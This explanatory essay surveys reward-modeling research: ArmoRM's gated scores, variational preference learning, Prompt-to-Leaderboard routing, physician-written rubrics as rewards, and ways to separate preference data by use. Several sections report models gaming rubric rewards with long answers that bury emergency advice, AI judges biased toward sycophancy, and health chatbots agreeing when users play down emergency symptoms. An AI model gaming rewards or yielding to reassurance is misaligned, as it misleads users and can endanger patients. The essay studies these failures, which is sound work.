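*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small extra network, called the gate, weights the scores based only on the prompt.

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for friendliness and 0.4 for correctness, and another scores the reverse. If the gate gives friendliness 70% of the weight for a birthday poem, the first answer wins by 0.75 to 0.55. If it gives correctness 90% of the weight for a question about a dose, the second wins by 0.85 to 0.45.

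ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench test, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built from. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the gate, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings, and Wang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for verbosity because most of its scores rose with length.

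ArmoRM's gate learned from ordinary comparisons in ten datasets. If raters reward friendliness in answers to medical questions, the gate can learn to weight friendliness there too, so a developer may want to set some of the weights by hand. Another option is to train the chatbot to cope with uncertainty about the weights, which *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) tries with mixtures of ArmoRM's scores. *reward-lens* (2026) examined ArmoRM's internal layers and found that the point at which a preference forms varies far more from pair to pair than in a single-score Skywork model. This would fit a model that treats different prompts differently, but it doesn't show that the weights are good.

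### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

Variational preference learning does not require users to state their occupation. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder that turns several of a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model uses these numbers along with the text to score new answers, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another.

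The researchers tested this on artificial users. One type always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the test left out pairs on which the two agreed. An ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, and the new method 76%. With four types and a smaller language model, the figures were 53% and 61%. In simulated robot tasks, half as many questions were needed when the most informative ones were asked first.

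Newer methods put the user's past choices into the model's input, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). But *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) found that telling a small model to attend to which answers the user had preferred brought no consistent improvement.

More seriously, real users may not have types worth inferring, since Eldagla and colleagues found almost no stable personal tastes among real raters. Even a nurse's own past choices may mislead if they came from casual use. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this problem by keeping the user's preference and request the same and changing only the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other.

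### Rankings for one prompt, reward models for one field

Some systems separate preference data by prompt rather than by user. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 chatbots on a given prompt. A router can then send the prompt to the chatbot with the highest score.

The method is meant for rare kinds of questions. Requests about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL ranking would take about a million votes in total. A model trained on all the votes can apply what it has learned from similar prompts to the SQL requests.

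In a live test on Arena, the best router scored 1,389, which was 25 points above the best single chatbot available to it. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that a 100-point lead on this kind of scale means winning 64% of votes, so 25 points means about 54%. When Frick and colleagues compared each system's worst category, the router's lead was 51 points, or about 57% of votes. A router also beat each individual chatbot in a smaller group on LiveBench, whose questions have checkable answers, so votes can help identify the more accurate chatbot. But the router learns from Arena's voters, so if they prefer the wrong chatbot for questions about leases, it will send those questions to that chatbot.

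*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) predicts from the prompt how well each chatbot will score with a given reward model, so it doesn't need votes between chatbots. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) uses a router during training to choose among several reward models.

Training a separate reward model for each field separates the data most completely. Such a model can be very accurate within its field but little better than chance outside it, as Razin and colleagues' maths-only reward models were. *DogeRM* (2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by merging a general reward model with a language model trained on a field such as maths or coding. This helps because specialist text is easier to find than specialist preferences. A merged model might learn pharmacology from textbooks, but textbooks don't show which of two answers a nurse would prefer during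 a shift.

### Scoring guides written by experts

A scoring guide, or rubric, lists what a good answer to a particular question must contain or avoid. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. An AI judge checks each answer against the criteria.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such guides into a training signal. In one version, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall avoided 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

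For the man who asks whether he can add a cold remedy to his maximum dose of paracetamol, a guide might score answers on four criteria, regardless of which answer he prefers: a warning that the remedy also contains paracetamol (essential), the daily limit (important), advice to check labels (optional), and no claim that the remedy is mild enough to take (pitfall). The terse correct answer gives the warning and avoids the pitfall, so it earns 1.9 of 2.9 points, or 66%. A sympathetic wrong answer that mentions the limit and the labels earns only 34%.

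Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Guide written by an AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Guide written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Guide written by an AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

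In these guided versions, the AI judge saw the whole guide and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. Guides written for each question also worked better than a fixed list of general criteria for every prompt. AI judges that follow only general principles may have the same weakness as the fixed list, because a principle such as "be accurate" doesn't specify which drugs contain paracetamol. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces judging by general principles alone to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles.

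Expert time still seems to matter. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that about 1,000 expert-curated examples raised scores on an independent test of instruction-following by 8.4 points. It also cites an accuracy gap of roughly 27 points between guides written by people and those written by models. Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap when the AI could work from a reference answer, so experts may be able to contribute good answers instead of long lists of criteria. To spread expert effort further, *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses HealthBench's criteria for health data tasks into 29 reusable ones.

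An automatic check amounts to a guide with a single criterion. Such checks can supply the whole reward for many maths and coding tasks, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses that they depend on a verifiable answer. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with guides for open ones did better than using either alone.

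These methods already let developers train models for parts of medicine, science, maths and coding without asking users which answer they prefer. But most of the medical experiments used small open models, and the big developers' public summaries don't give the share of professional training that comes from guides.

### Higher scores, worse answers

When a score adds up criteria, a wrong answer can beat a correct one by meeting enough optional criteria. Suppose the guide for the cold remedy had six more optional items, such as resting and drinking water. The sympathetic wrong answer could include all six and earn 2.8 of 4.7 points, or 60%, while the terse correct answer would fall to 40%.

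*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in training. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
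| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on added-up criteria wrote answers four times as long. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Length wasn't the main cause, since cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged. Grouping helped more, because a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. But even the grouped version stayed well below the original model on appropriateness. (An AI judge produced both scores, so they aren't clinicians' verdicts.)

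*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar reversal. A judge using the scoring guide preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the guide's weight went to things an answer should contain, which a model can satisfy by saying more.

Experts can also recognise quality that they didn't write into the guide. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between pairs, the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended one, compared with 0.15 when they scored the work against expert-written guides. The pairwise choices also took less than half the time.

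The size of that difference partly reflects the set-up. The researchers created the quality levels by changing the instructions to Claude, and the guides may not have covered what changed. When judgments were counted individually, the gap was smaller, at 67% to 54%. Still, the result is a good reason to keep collecting lawyers' preferences even where a guide exists, and a developer can use them to replace lay votes on a lease.

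### Tone, length and when to push back

Preference data remain useful for matters that a guide covers badly, such as how warm an answer should sound or how long it should be. But voters don't always prefer the length that professionals need. *RSI Arena* found that people prefer longer and more formatted answers, and Arena's main ranking now corrects for this. *InclusionMed* (2026) also adjusts for length when it reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries.

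Deciding when to push back is harder, because it is partly a matter of manners and partly of fact. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Arena's and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this was appropriate, since the user was often right.

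The datasets differed when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. In Arena's votes, the preference for agreeable answers also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, but in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Developers who rely on preference data to determine when a model pushes back should therefore look closely at whose preferences they are using.

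### How popular taste can return through an AI judge

AI judges have normally been trained on preference data themselves, so popular taste can influence their scores even when experts write the criteria. Suppose a physician writes the criterion "explains the risk clearly". A judge that learned from pooled votes to associate warmth with good answers may decide that a warm, vague explanation meets the criterion and a blunt, precise one does not.

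The general mechanism is well established. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus biases such as verbosity and sycophancy, and warns that training can increase the biased part. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one way this can happen by training a small Llama model with guides that emphasised values such as supportiveness, and with matching guides that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the guides that emphasised these values. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had selected values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

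Neither study traces a judge's bias back to casual users. To do that, researchers could train one judge on casual users' choices and another on professionals', then have both apply the same guide to the same answers.

Adding a second judge is only a partial safeguard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another family and looks for a widening gap. This can catch a chatbot learning to match preferences specific to the training judge, but not preferences that both judges share, which are quite possible if both learned from similar votes.

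### Chest pain in the middle of a joke

A man is joking with a chatbot about football. He mentions that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs, then asks who won the 1998 World Cup.

A system that chooses the reward model by user would rely on his past preference for short, funny replies. Choosing by account would rely on his personal subscription, and choosing by opening topic would rely on football. All three methods would train the chatbot to answer his message mentioning chest pain by the standards of casual chat. A system that classifies each message might detect the chest pain and apply medical standards.

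Then he writes, "It's probably just the curry." On its own, this message is about food. The classifier has to consider the earlier messages too, and the medical standard should keep applying until he gives real information that changes the assessment.

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. It notes that emergencies can surface during routine conversations about diet or exercise. Its simulated users mentioned symptoms gradually and then played them down. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but stopped treating them as urgent when the user gave a reassuring explanation. One agreed that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks "can be normal" after the user suggested that babies sleep a lot.

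This happened with both general models and MedGemma, a model fine-tuned for medicine. So sending the man to a specialist medical model wouldn't be enough, unless its training also rewarded holding firm. A dedicated health product doesn't solve the problem either. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated it in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care.

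Classifying by message also produces mistakes. Suppose 100 of every million casual messages mention a symptom that needs urgent care, and a classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It misses five urgent messages and sends about 10,000 ordinary ones to the medical standard. Those false alarms are tolerable if the medical standard still allows a plain answer about football, but not if it adds a warning about hospitals to every answer. A safer design would apply a few emergency criteria to every segment, including jokes, so that they still apply when a message is misclassified.

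### What separation costs

Separating preference data by use leaves less data to train each reward model. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a reward model trained only on professional use would have 200 comparisons, and dividing those equally among nurses, lawyers and programmers would leave fewer than 70 for each. Sharing most of the model between segments, as Prompt-to-Leaderboard does between prompts, reduces this problem but brings back some of the majority's influence.

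Using information about the user can also reduce privacy. A reward model that uses occupation needs someone to record it, while companies say they remove identifying details before training. Poddar and colleagues' method needs only a few of a user's choices, but those can be revealing too. Classifying the message avoids most of this problem because the relevant details, such as chest pain, are already in the text.

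A more awkward problem is that a model with information about its users can tell each group what it likes to hear. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, although user context didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this with questions that contain false claims tailored to the user's profile. These studies concern the information a chatbot receives when it answers, not separate reward models. But a reward model trained only on lawyers' choices could similarly learn to favour the mistakes lawyers prefer, and lawyers would be unlikely to object to them.

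### Separating or reweighting

The table shows how often each policy gives people the answer they prefer in the earlier worked example. In that example, 68% of comparisons come from casual users, who mostly prefer answer A, and the rest come from professionals, who mostly prefer B.

| Policy | Casual users | Professionals | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone (no reweighting) | 70% | 20% | 54% |
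| B for everyone (professionals get half the weight) | 30% | 80% | 46% |
| Separate answers, use always identified correctly | 70% | 80% | 73% |
| Separate answers, use identified correctly 90% of the time | 66% | 74% | 69% |

When the context is visible and the two groups want different things, separation is clearly better. In this example, it beats giving everyone A if the system identifies the use correctly more than about 59% of the time. If both groups want the same thing and professional questions are just rare, splitting the data wastes it, and the developer would do better to keep one model and add or reweight professional comparisons.

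Preference data can't be separated by use when the context is hidden. Reweighting can then determine which group a single answer suits, as the first two rows show, but it can't satisfy both. If B corrects a real error, an expert guide or an automatic check is the better remedy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data by the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the type of content, then reweighting it so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed. A developer could combine methods by using the reweighted data to train a reward model that also receives context.

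A chatbot can sometimes get missing context by asking, "Is this for you or for a patient?" This works only if the reward model scores such questions well, which Meta's model of thumbs-up clicks did not do.
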